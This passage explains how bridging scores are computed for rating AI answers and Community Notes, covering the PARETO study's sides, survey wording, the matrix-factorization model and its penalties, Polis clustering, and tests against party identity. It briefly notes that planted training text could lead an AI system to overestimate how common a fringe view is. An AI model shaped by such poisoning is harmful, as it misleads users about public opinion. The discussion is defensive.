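Results are difficult to average across issues when the sides differ from issue to issue. Supporting the policy is the liberal position on a carbon tax but the conservative one on the death penalty, so an average for all supporters would mean little. Stray and colleagues therefore labelled the two positions on each issue liberal and conservative before combining the results. They defend this labelling on the grounds that the labelled positions correlate positively across all the issues.

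The labels "conservative" and "liberal" apply to positions rather than people, so someone who favours both the death penalty and stricter gun control is on the conservative side of the first issue and the liberal side of the second. Scores might therefore differ if the sides were self-described conservatives and liberals.

Finding the answer of maximum equal approval doesn't require labels, because the size of the gap is the same whichever side comes first. The balanced answer would still have won on 12 issues without the labels "liberal" and "conservative". The researchers needed them only to say which way a model leans overall. In a country where issues don't line up along one axis, a builder could report results issue by issue and leave out the overall lean.

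### Who chooses the question

The researchers chose both the issues and the questions. They searched a large archive of opinion polls and considered how often pollsters had asked each question, how credible the surveys were, how complex the wording was, and how clearly it separated the main positions. For gun control they found several established questions, including one about favouring stricter laws and one about whether gun rights or control of gun ownership mattered more. They decided to ask people to choose between stricter gun control and protecting "broad Second Amendment rights". Someone who wants background checks and also supports a general right to own a gun might say yes to stricter laws in the first question but choose Second Amendment rights in this one.

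The wording of a question can change which side a person is on. PARETO's question about unions is whether people approve of them. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026) reports that in the Gallup poll where 52% of Republicans approved of unions, 19% wanted unions to have more influence and 49% wanted them to have less. At least 33% of Republicans therefore approve of unions without wanting them to gain influence. These Republicans are on the pro-union side under PARETO's question, but they would not be if the question were whether people want stronger unions.

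Small differences in wording matter for the same reason. PARETO's canonical question on student debt mentions cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but the positions participants chose from don't mention an amount. A person could easily support the limited policy and oppose the unlimited one.

The survey question also has to match the item's topic. One Reddit prompt in the deportation set is about whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour for speaking Spanish. The study sorts the answer's raters by their view of mass deportation, although the prompt is mainly about what the law allows. A builder can check for such mismatches by reading each prompt next to its canonical question. That is feasible for 200 prompts, but a public chatbot receives too many different questions for anyone to write a survey question for each.

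Even a question with the same wording can produce different results online and by telephone. Pew Research Center's *Greater support for death penalty in online panel surveys than telephone surveys* compares polls from September 2019, in which 65% of online respondents and 55% of telephone respondents favoured the death penalty. A change in the size of the sides does not necessarily affect the score, but the people who switch sides may rate the answers differently, which would change the averages.

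### Unequal sides, undecided raters and third positions

Issue positions often divide people unevenly. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, 71% approved of unions and 21% disapproved. If PARETO's raters had split the same way, an answer with 19 ratings would have had about four from the smaller side. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives helps only as far as ideology predicts the position. A short screening survey that asks the canonical question first would solve the problem, at extra cost.

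Another 8% in the Gallup poll gave no opinion. PARETO records one of two positions for every rating, so undecided people end up on a side too. Suppose an answer's average approval is 0.80 among committed supporters, 0.30 among committed opponents and 0.55 among undecided people. If a fifth of each side is undecided, the sides' averages become 0.75 and 0.35. The gap between them is then 0.40 instead of 0.50, so the answer looks less divisive than it is among committed people.

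Dropping the undecided has a drawback too, because the remaining raters would be better educated than the public. In the same poll, 12% of people with no more than a high school education gave no opinion on unions, compared with 4% of college graduates. A better solution is to offer "not sure" as an answer, ask everyone else how strongly they hold their view, and publish the undecided raters' approval separately.

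A question with only two answers also hides any third position that many people hold. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed two main sides per issue. For future work they suggest proportionally representative clustering, which chooses a fixed number of positions, k, to represent a population of n people. This method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar views. With 1,000 people and four positions, a like-minded group of 250 would be represented even if others thought its arguments were weak.

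With this method, a builder chooses k instead of choosing the sides. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit for testing answers, and that deciding which groups are significant is perhaps the hardest part of the method. He also warns that someone could manipulate an AI system into overestimating how many people hold a fringe view, for example by planting text in its training data. A builder who takes the size of each group from a survey, instead of asking a model to estimate it, is less vulnerable to this.

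## Inferring sides from rating patterns

Past ratings can replace a survey question, because two people who keep rating the same items in opposite ways are probably opponents on something. According to X's guide to Community Notes, a note needs agreement between contributors "who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings". Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule, under which a note appears on a post only after people who previously disagreed in their ratings agree that it is helpful.

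If sides are inferred, the builder doesn't need to ask a survey question for every topic, but does need many more ratings per person. Participants in the PARETO study each rated four AI answers. The original Community Notes model excludes anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so it would have excluded all of these participants.

### How the model places raters and items

The model that Wojcik and colleagues built for Birdwatch predicts each rating from a short sum:

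$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here u is a rater and n is an item, here a note. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The global intercept μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept i_u reflects how lenient rater u is. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the item on the axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The item intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the bridging score.

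Suppose the global intercept is 0.2, the rater's intercept is 0.1 and the item's intercept is 0.3. If the rater's factor is 0.8 and the item's is 0.5, their product adds 0.4 and the predicted rating is 1.0. For a rater with the same intercept but a factor of −0.8, the product subtracts 0.4 and the predicted rating is 0.2. The item's intercept adds 0.3 to both predictions.

A computer estimates these numbers from the ratings alone. It first gives every rater and note a small random factor. It then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the actual ratings and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Raters who like the same notes end up on the same side of zero, because a single factor for each note then predicts how all of them rate it.

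Fitting the model takes modest computing power, even at X's scale. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, using two factors for each rater and each note instead of one. The 300 rounds of adjustment took about three hours on one graphics processor.

### The loss and the two penalties

"Error" here means the following loss, which the fit makes as small as possible:

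$$\sum_{(u,n)} (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big) + \lambda_f\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big).$$

The first sum covers only the cells of the rating matrix that contain a rating. The other terms are the regularization, which penalizes large values to limit how much a few ratings can affect the model's estimates. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts, λ_i, at 0.15 and the penalty on factors, λ_f, at 0.03.

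The fivefold difference in penalties is deliberate. When either a high intercept or a large factor could explain a note's approval, the smaller penalty on the factor leads the model to attribute the approval to shared viewpoint first. A note can get a high intercept only if raters in different positions find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, which could damage the programme's reputation.

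### Three items with ten ratings each

A small example shows what the penalties do. Fix every rater's position at +1 or −1, and set the global intercept and all rater intercepts to zero. The best intercept i and factor f for one item then solve two equations:

$$(N+\lambda_i)\,i + S f = R, \qquad S\, i + (N+\lambda_f) f = T,$$

where N is the number of ratings, S the sum of the raters' positions, R the sum of the ratings, and T the sum of each rating multiplied by the rater's position. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with both penalties at 0.03.

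| Ratings | Plain mean | Item intercept | Item factor | Intercept, equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 helpful from +1, 5 helpful from −1 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0 | 0.997 |
| 10 helpful from +1 | 1.00 | 0.166 | 0.831 | 0.499 |
| 8 helpful from +1, 2 unhelpful from −1 | 0.80 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.499 |

The item with approval from both sides has an intercept nearly equal to its plain mean. The one-sided item has the same plain mean but an intercept of only 0.166. Nobody at −1 rated it, so the ratings alone can't distinguish broad appeal from appeal only to people at +1. Any intercept and factor that add up to 1 would predict the ten ratings perfectly. The penalties determine the split, making the factor five times as large as the intercept. Even a million ratings from the same side would leave the intercept at about 0.167.

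With equal penalties, the model would split the credit evenly, and the one-sided item's intercept would triple to about 0.50. So when one side has not voted, only the unequal penalties keep the intercept low. They build in the assumption that approval from one side is mostly partisan until someone on the other side votes.

When both sides have voted, an item's intercept depends mainly on the form of the model, and the penalties have little effect. The divisive item's intercept is 0.490 with unequal penalties and 0.499 with equal ones. Both values are near the midpoint between its supporters' average rating of 1 and its opponents' average of 0, so the two opponents together affect the intercept about as much as the eight supporters do.

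A single vote can change the intercept a lot. If nine raters at +1 and one at −1 all rate an item helpful, the intercept is 0.960. If the rater at −1 votes unhelpful instead, it falls to 0.483. Without that rater's vote, it would be about 0.17. Using the intercept alone would therefore let one person decide whether the item counts as bridging, which is a good reason to require several ratings from each side.

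A different problem is that an item rated only by people near the middle can look highly bridging. Ten helpful ratings from people at +1 give an intercept of 0.166, but ten from people at +0.5 give 0.44, and ten from people at +0.1 give 0.94. The intercept estimates how a rater at zero would respond, and ratings from people at +0.1 are good evidence of that but poor evidence of how committed opponents would respond. A rule that requires both positive and negative raters won't catch the problem if they sit at 0.1 and −0.1, but requiring some ratings from people well away from zero would.

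These intercepts can't be compared with the thresholds that Community Notes uses. In a real fit, the global and rater intercepts account for part of the approval, and the raters' positions are estimates that seldom equal exactly 1. If those two intercepts added up to 0.3 in the example, the item that both sides liked would have an intercept of 0.69 instead of 0.985.

The values also depend on counting each penalty once per item, however many ratings the item has. Wojcik and colleagues' formula could also be read as counting it once per rating, but Andreou and Sirivianos count it once per item to match X's published code. Counting it once per rating would give the three items values of 0.87, 0.16 and 0.42. The items would stay in the same order, but a threshold chosen for one version would be wrong for the other.

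### From the intercept to a published note

In 2022, Birdwatch first removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. This left 7,088 of the 15,368 notes and 3,261 of the 7,544 raters, but kept 77% of the ratings. The system then fitted the model and provisionally labelled notes "helpful" if their intercept was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

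Birdwatch then checked how often each person's early ratings matched the notes' provisional labels and dropped anyone who matched less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of the remaining raters and ratings. The system refitted the model without them and applied the same thresholds to get the final labels.

About one in five of the original raters therefore affected the final scores. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it may also change who makes up each side. People who consistently reject notes that both camps like will fail the 66% test, and so will committed partisans who reject every note that helps the other camp. If one camp has more such people, it loses more raters. A builder who copies this step should check how many raters remain on each side and how far apart they are.

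Ten ratings are few for estimating a person's position, so it matters which items they rate. Suppose the items' factors are known, and actual ratings typically differ from predictions by 0.35. Ten items with factors of ±0.5 then give a standard error of about 0.22 for the rater's position. With ten bland items whose factors are ±0.1, the standard error is 1.1, too large to show even which side the person is on. A builder with a limited budget should therefore include some divisive items in everyone's set, even if nobody intends to publish them.

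### The pipeline today

X still uses the basic model but has added a good deal to it. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) documents several versions of the model that use different parts of the data. The Core model covers notes rated mostly by people in places where the programme is well established, such as the United States. An Expansion model covers places where the programme launched more recently. Other models cover separate groups of contributors, and each scores a note only if at least 80% of the note's ratings come from its group.

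Each topic model uses only the ratings of notes on one topic. The system sorts posts into topics by looking for chosen keywords, then trains a classifier that can recognize related posts without those words. Topic models don't filter out unhelpful raters, because the filter removes too many ratings from the smaller datasets. A rater's position in a topic model can differ from their position in the Core model. A side inferred from a topic model is closer to a position on an issue, though a topic still covers many separate policy questions.

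According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current pipeline now requires more than a high intercept. The size of a note's factor must also stay below 0.5, which blocks notes that appeal strongly to one side. The pipeline also sets minimums for net helpful ratings (helpful minus unhelpful). In the group models, the default is at least four from the minority side. With such a minimum, the lone opponent in the example above could no longer cause an item to pass.

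Raters' signs also matter for rejecting notes. Since February 2025, a note has received the "not helpful" label if at least three raters on each side of zero have rated it, the average helpfulness on each side is at most 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3. A note with averages of 0.35 and 0.20 would be rejected, but one with 0.40 on both sides would not, because the mean is above 0.3. Unlike the intercept, this rule counts the votes on each side directly, so it works much like a score with two declared groups.

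Raters can also say why they dislike a note. If "incorrect" is unusually common among raters who the model predicts are unlikely to choose it, the note must meet a higher threshold.

X continues to change the system. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. Andreou and Sirivianos list a "Gaussian aggregation" among the current components. Every component still gives each rater a single position.

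The intercept nevertheless explains most of the difference between published and rejected notes. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a one-factor version of the model to 1.57 million notes and compared the intercepts with X's decisions. A randomly chosen published note has a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time. The figure drops to 88% when the comparison includes notes that X neither published nor rejected. The extra rules probably matter most for these notes.

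A requirement for ratings from both sides is harder to meet in small communities. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, and only Hindi remained below the overall rate. The rule itself apparently does not disadvantage Greek notes, but too few people rate them. Inferring sides within a small language group will probably leave many items unscored.

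### What the fit leaves open

A fitted axis has no labels, and several of its features, including its sign, are arbitrary. Flipping the sign of every rater's and item's factor leaves each product of the two unchanged, so the predictions and intercepts also stay the same. The same group of people could therefore be at +1 in one fit and at −1 in the next. This doesn't affect the scores, but anyone comparing positions across fits must first make the directions match.

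Doubling all the rater factors and halving all the item factors changes no prediction, so only the penalties make one scale preferable to another. The limit of 0.5 on a note's factor is therefore meaningful only with the penalties and data for which X chose it. A builder who changes the penalties needs to choose a new limit.

The zero point has more serious consequences because it affects the bridging scores. Adding a constant c to every rater's factor and subtracting c times f_n from each item's intercept again leaves all the predictions unchanged. But moving zero by 0.2 towards the supporters of the divisive item in the table would raise its intercept from 0.490 to 0.591 with no new votes. The data can't show which zero is right, so the penalties determine the zero point as well.

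The choice of zero matters most when one side has more raters. The penalty on rater factors is lowest when the average rater sits at zero, so it pulls the zero towards the larger side. Suppose 80 raters at +1 like an item and 20 at −1 dislike it. With zero halfway between the sides, the item's intercept is 0.50, ignoring the small effect of the penalty. With zero at the average rater, the intercept would be 0.80, the plain mean of the ratings. The penalty on item intercepts can pull the zero the other way, so a real fit will usually fall between the two. A builder who wants the two sides to count equally can give them equal total weight in the fit, or move the zero to the midpoint between them afterwards and recalculate the intercepts.

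With two or more axes, the fit also doesn't determine the rotation. Each rater and item is a point on a map, and rotating all the points by the same angle doesn't change the predictions or the penalty. The horizontal axis might separate left from right in one solution and mix that division with another in the next. Andreou and Sirivianos deal with this by rotating the map so that the notes vary most along the first axis. The intercept doesn't depend on the rotation, but the effect of a limit on the first factor alone would. Limiting the item's distance from the centre instead avoids this.

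The axis also has no predetermined meaning. On political posts it may separate left from right, but on AI answers it could separate raters who prefer short answers from those who prefer long ones. To interpret it, the builder has to read the items at each end or compare raters' positions with something they have declared. Checking whether one axis is enough requires a separate test of the model on ratings that weren't used to fit it.

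### Sorting raters into clusters

To draw its map of participants, Polis counts an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then compresses each participant's votes into two coordinates that keep as much of the variation between people as possible. It finds the opinion groups on the map with a method called k-means.

K-means begins with a chosen number of centres, k. It assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis does this for every number of clusters it allows and keeps the result with the best-separated clusters. To measure separation, it compares each person's average distance to members of their own cluster, a, with the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster, b:

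$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The result is close to 1 for someone deep inside a distinct cluster and close to 0 for someone on the boundary between clusters. Polis then applies the product formula, which it calls group-informed consensus, to the votes in each cluster.

K-means always returns clusters, even when people are spread evenly across the map. If the average separation is low, the "groups" may be only convenient divisions of a continuous range of opinion, so a builder should report the average separation with the score. A common way to handle missing votes is to fill each gap with the statement's average vote, but this puts people who have voted little near the middle of the map, where one more vote can move them to another group.

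Anthropic's 2023 project *Collective Constitutional AI* used Polis to help write rules for an AI model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, filling only 3% to 4% of the rating matrix. Polis identified two opinion groups from these votes, without needing participants' party affiliation. Anthropic turned statements with high group-informed consensus into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. But participants voted on principles, and people who agree that a chatbot should be impartial can still disagree about whether a particular answer is impartial.

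### Clusters compared with a continuous axis

The three items from the earlier example show that the two methods can treat the same votes very differently. For the Polis formula scores in the table, raters at +1 form one cluster and raters at −1 form the other.

| Ratings | Community Notes intercept | Polis product |
|---|---|---|
| 5 helpful from each side | 0.985 | 0.73 |
| 10 helpful from +1 | 0.166 | 0.46 |
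| 8 helpful from +1, 2 unhelpful from −1 | 0.490 | 0.23 |

Both methods rank the item with support from both sides first, but they order the other two differently. Polis treats a group with no votes as if half of it approved, so an item that one side hasn't rated ranks above an item that side opposes. The Community Notes model treats one-sided praise as mostly partisan, so the item that the other side hasn't rated ranks last. Neither assumption is always right. If people choose what to rate, missing ratings may mean that the other side never saw the item. If the builder assigns items at random, missing ratings reveal nothing about what that side thinks, and the best solution is to collect them before scoring.

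A score based on the lowest approval in any cluster depends on where the cluster boundaries fall. Suppose 40 raters are on the left, 20 in the middle and 40 on the right, and a statement wins approval from 10% of the left and 90% of the other two groups. If two clusters split the middle evenly, the lowest approval is 26%. If the whole middle joins the left, it is 37%, and if the middle forms its own cluster, it is 10%. Polis redraws its clusters as more votes come in, so a statement's score can change solely because the boundaries moved.

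On a continuous axis, a small shift in one rater's position changes an item's intercept and factor only slightly, because there is no boundary to cross. With the same raters placed at −1, 0 and +1, the item's intercept is 0.58 and its factor is 0.40. But the model assumes that approval rises or falls in a straight line along the axis, so it predicts 58% approval in the middle, where the true figure is 90%, and 18% on the left, where it is 10%. The straight line fits especially poorly when centrists like an item and both ends dislike it. Such an item has a factor of zero, as does one with the same moderate approval everywhere.

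An intercept of 0.58 also hides the item's low approval on the left. An item with 58% approval in all three groups would have the same intercept, with a factor of zero. A builder who ranks items on a continuous axis should therefore use the factor as well, as Community Notes does through its limit on the factor. In their work with peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues combined the two numbers by measuring each statement's distance from a target with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 2. This penalizes slant only mildly. For a statement with an intercept of 1, a factor of 0.4 increases the distance by as much as lowering the intercept by 0.08 would. Another option is to subtract the size of the factor from the intercept, which estimates the lower of the item's approval levels at −1 and +1. The result is easier to compare with a lowest-approval score, but it is reliable only if people near both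 ends have rated the item.

Clusters are easier than a factorization to explain to the people whose ratings they use. A builder can publish the share of each group that approved, and anyone can multiply the shares by hand to check the score. A factorization produces numbers such as 0.985 that don't correspond to any count of voters. X partly makes up for this by publishing the code and rating data for Community Notes, so outsiders can run the whole calculation themselves.

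Both methods, like declared party, are vulnerable to people who misrepresent their side. A person can misreport a party in one click. Building a false rating history takes longer, and entry requirements make it harder, but a person who does so can then supply the missing approval from the "other side". *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists six months of activity on X and a verified phone number among the requirements. Andreou and Sirivianos nevertheless cite a 2025 simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

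Clusters usually work better for a consultation with a few hundred people who vote on many of the same statements, because participants can see and dispute the groups. For a large system in which most raters see different items, a continuous axis makes better use of scattered ratings and avoids sudden changes at a boundary. A builder who uses a continuous axis should set a minimum number of ratings from each side and check how much the scores change when the penalties are changed.

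## Does the inferred axis match political identity?

The Community Notes axis has no labels, and *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) warns against reading positive and negative factors as named political camps. To test whether the axis corresponds to party, researchers have mainly used surveys in which people state their party and lists of the politicians X users follow.

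### Notes judged by people who stated their party

Twitter ran the most direct test. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022, excluding Birdwatch participants. Every respondent saw a potentially misleading tweet, and one group also saw a note and rated how helpful it was for understanding the issue. At the end, respondents could state their party. Those who did were therefore judging notes that the model had chosen using sides inferred from ratings.

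The December survey compared the model with Birdwatch's original rule, the 84% threshold for "helpful" ratings. It used 38 notes that had done well under at least one of several ranking methods. The table shows the percentage of respondents who found the notes at least somewhat helpful, with margins of error.

| Stated party | All notes tested | Chosen by the 84% rule | Chosen by the factor model |
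|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 72.1 ± 3.2 | 71.3 ± 3.5 | 75.0 ± 5.7 |
| Independent | 42.6 ± 4.5 | 41.4 ± 4.8 | 51.5 ± 9.1 |
| Republican | 37.9 ± 6.1 | 35.4 ± 6.4 | 47.0 ± 12.4 |

Wojcik and colleagues report that the model's gain was about 3 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The gains in the table are 3.7 and 11.6 points when measured against the 84% rule alone. The gap between the parties shrank from 36 points to 28, as expected if the inferred axis is related to party.

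This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the two Republican estimates were independent, the margin of error on their difference would be about 14 points, which is larger than the gain. The true margin may be smaller because some notes passed both tests. The 84% rule was also a weak comparison. Judging by the number of respondents in related analyses, it accepted roughly nine-tenths of the notes tested, so its results would necessarily be close to the average. The model may also simply have selected better notes, which would raise approval more among Republicans because Democrats already liked most of the notes.

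The April survey tested 46 notes chosen by the model alone, and 78% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 48% of Republicans found them helpful. A lowest-approval score based on party would be 0.48, which few people would call bridging. This may be partly because the survey included notes with intercepts as low as 0.30, while Birdwatch required 0.40 to display a note. Many of the remaining Republicans were also neutral, and at least 70% of each party found the notes either helpful or neither helpful nor unhelpful.

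A 30-point gap between the parties is possible even if the inferred axis matches party perfectly. If Democrats are at −1 and Republicans at +1, a note with a factor of −0.15 has a 30-point gap in predicted approval. A factor that small wouldn't stop a note with a high intercept from passing.

The gap could also come from the rater intercepts. Suppose Republicans are 30 points less likely than Democrats to find any given note helpful, regardless of its content. The model can account for this by giving them lower intercepts, so their lower approval doesn't count against any particular note. A lowest-approval score based on party makes no such adjustment. The December results fit this explanation fairly well, because the parties were already 34 points apart on all the notes tested. A high item intercept doesn't guarantee majority support in both parties, so a builder who wants that has to check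 for it separately.

The size of the party gap also depends on what people are asked. In April, seeing a note made respondents less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and this effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the published coefficients imply that agreement with the note's claim rose from 38% to 72% among Democrats and from 36% to 54% among Republicans.

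### Positions estimated from the politicians people follow

The surveys covered only the United States. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025, revised March 2026) studied 13 countries in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They refitted the one-factor model to 133 million ratings of 1.45 million notes. X doesn't reveal which accounts belong to its raters, so they instead estimated the politics of the people whose posts had received notes.

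They began with accounts that followed at least three members of their country's parliament and had at least 25 followers themselves. Their method assumes that people tend to follow politicians who are close to them politically:

$$P(i \text{ follows } j) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\alpha_i + \beta_j - \gamma\lVert \varphi_i - \varphi_j\rVert^2\right).$$

Here αᵢ reflects how many accounts user i follows, βⱼ reflects how popular politician j is, and φᵢ and φⱼ are their positions. User i is less likely to follow j the further apart their positions are. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti approximated the positions with correspondence analysis, which places users who follow similar sets of politicians near one another. Its first dimension is the division that best explains who follows whom.

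That dimension has no political label either. To label it, the researchers matched the average position of each party's politicians with the Global Party Survey, in which experts place parties on various scales. They used a left-right scale and an "anti-elite" scale, which measures criticism of elites and institutions. As a check, they had a language model pick out users whose profiles identified them as left or right, and found that the left-right scale separated the two groups. In Poland, where the main right-wing party supports some left-leaning economic policies, the two groups appeared in reverse order.

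The researchers then tested how well an author's position predicts whether the notes on that author's posts mostly have positive or negative factors. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve). If higher positions mean further left and notes on left-leaning posts tend to have positive factors, as they did in this fit, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(x_+ > x_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(x_+ = x_-),$$

where x₊ is the position of a random author whose notes are mostly positive and x₋ that of a random author whose notes are mostly negative. Suppose three authors with mostly positive notes are at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two with mostly negative notes are at 0.5 and 0.1. The author with positive notes is further left in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation 1.

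The table shows the AUC for seven of the countries using the division in who follows whom, each of the two survey scales alone, and both scales together.

| Country | Who follows whom | Left-right | Anti-elite | Both scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Poland | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.767 |
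| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.816 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 | 0.718 |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report an average of 0.808 across the 13 countries for the first measure, ranging from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland, although their detailed results put Argentina higher still. The inferred axis clearly has political content in every country. But with an AUC of 0.82, the best dividing line would put only about 74% of authors in the right group, assuming the two groups are equally large and their positions follow bell curves of the same width. For Israel, the figure would be about 67%.

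The inferred axis matches party more closely for politicians than for their followers. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had positive ones. Among accounts that mostly followed one party's politicians, the figures were 85.1% for Republicans and 82.2% for Democrats. A builder who checks an inferred axis only against well-known partisans will therefore overestimate how well it fits everyone else.

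Outside the United States, the axis does not always separate left from right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name Japan and Brazil as countries where it partly aligns with attitudes to elites. In Brazil, the anti-elite scale predicts little on its own but raises the AUC from 0.726 to 0.767 when combined with the left-right scale. In Japan, adding it doesn't improve on the left-right scale alone, so the evidence for a separate anti-elite component is weak. The evidence is much clearer in Argentina, where the anti-elite scale predicts the sign of a note's factor far better than the left-right scale does.

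All four American figures are the same, so they can't show whether left-right or anti-elite attitudes matter more. The figures are probably the same because the country has only two main parties. With two parties, any scale from the expert survey puts users in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

American politics may also influence the axis in other countries. Of the people who rated a Japanese note, 59.6% also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who rated an American note also rated a Japanese one. The researchers fitted all countries together, and notes on left-leaning accounts' posts tended to have positive factors in all 13 countries. They attribute this shared direction to people who rate notes from several countries. A builder who pools countries should therefore test the axis in each one, since a good fit in the largest could hide a poor fit in the others.

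### The raters' own party

All these figures compare the factors of notes with the politics of the people who wrote the posts, so they don't show which party the raters support. If a note criticising a Republican senator has a negative factor, raters at the negative end of the axis tended to like it. Those raters may be Democrats, independents, or Republicans who dislike that senator. The sample is also more political than X as a whole, because every post author follows at least three members of parliament.

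The sources cited in notes give more direct evidence about the contributors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 109 American news outlets and averaged the factors of the contributors who cited each one. These averages correlated at 0.74 with the outlets' political slant, as rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. But averaging hides differences between contributors, so the correlation between individuals' factors and the slant of what they read would probably be lower.

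In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied partisanship among contributors during the Birdwatch pilot. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's summary, contributors' partisanship strongly predicted their ratings, and they preferred to challenge posts by political opponents. However, MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases.

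Raters are harder to place when they choose to rate notes on their opponents' posts. Someone who rates only notes on Republican posts and finds them all helpful could be a Democrat or a lenient rater, and the model's unequal penalties favour viewpoint over leniency as the explanation. Showing everyone some notes on posts from both parties would separate the two.

The axis also reflects mostly what divides the most active raters, because every rating counts equally in the model's loss. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of ratings. They inferred political leanings from how people rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, and found that the most active raters were considerably more polarized than the rest. The axis may match party better among these raters than among occasional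 ones, but this study can't confirm that, because it inferred leanings from the same kind of ratings that produce the axis.

A close match between the inferred axis and party would not prove that party is the only division among raters. Research on legislatures by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks shows that when parties are strongly polarized, a single dimension can fit the votes well even if legislators disagree about several separate issues. Andreou and Sirivianos, who found a second axis in Community Notes in 2026, cite this research.

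A builder with access to the raters can test whether the inferred axis matches party by asking a random sample of raters for their party and comparing the answers with their factors. Outsiders can't run this test on X. With 100 raters from each party and an AUC of about 0.82, the margin of error would be about 0.06, which is small enough to tell a strong match from a weak one.

### What happens to notes about elections

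If the inferred axis tracks party, notes on subjects that divide the parties will be the least likely to get a high score. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four elections, from one month before each vote to one week after. The table compares the percentage of these election notes that X displayed with the percentage of all notes that it displayed in the same period.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
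|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The American rate was less than half the overall rate, and the other three were about a quarter lower. These comparisons understate the difference between election notes and other notes, because "all notes" includes the election notes. If a third of the American notes were about the election, X would have displayed 18.6% of the other American notes. Among American notes that mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation, X displayed 39%.

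Election notes may contain more opinion and weaker sources, so their low display rates don't prove that the model rejected good notes. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the rule also treats topics differently. Most ratings concern political posts, so the axis mainly captures political disagreement. Raters on opposite sides of that axis may support the same football team, and their agreement on a note about football then counts as bridging, whereas a note about an election needs support from people who disagree about its topic.

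Equal treatment of the two ends of the axis doesn't guarantee equal results by political identity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no significant difference in display rates between notes with positive factors and those with negative ones. Yet among American posts that were still online and had proposed notes, X had displayed a note on 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors and 8.3% of those by left-leaning ones. Deleted posts explain some of this gap, because left-leaning authors seem to delete posts more often after X displays a note. Adjusted for the researchers' estimates of deletions, the rates would be 15.6% and 11.8%.

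In a country with many parties, a score with only two sides can't show large differences between parties on the same side. HIIG's *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* (2025), from a German internet research institute, covers almost 9,000 German-language notes with at least 20 ratings each. X displayed 4% of the notes on posts by the Greens, compared with 12% for all parties' posts and about 19% overall. Yet the displayed notes were roughly balanced between left and right, partly because posts by the Social Democrats, also on the left, had the most displayed notes.

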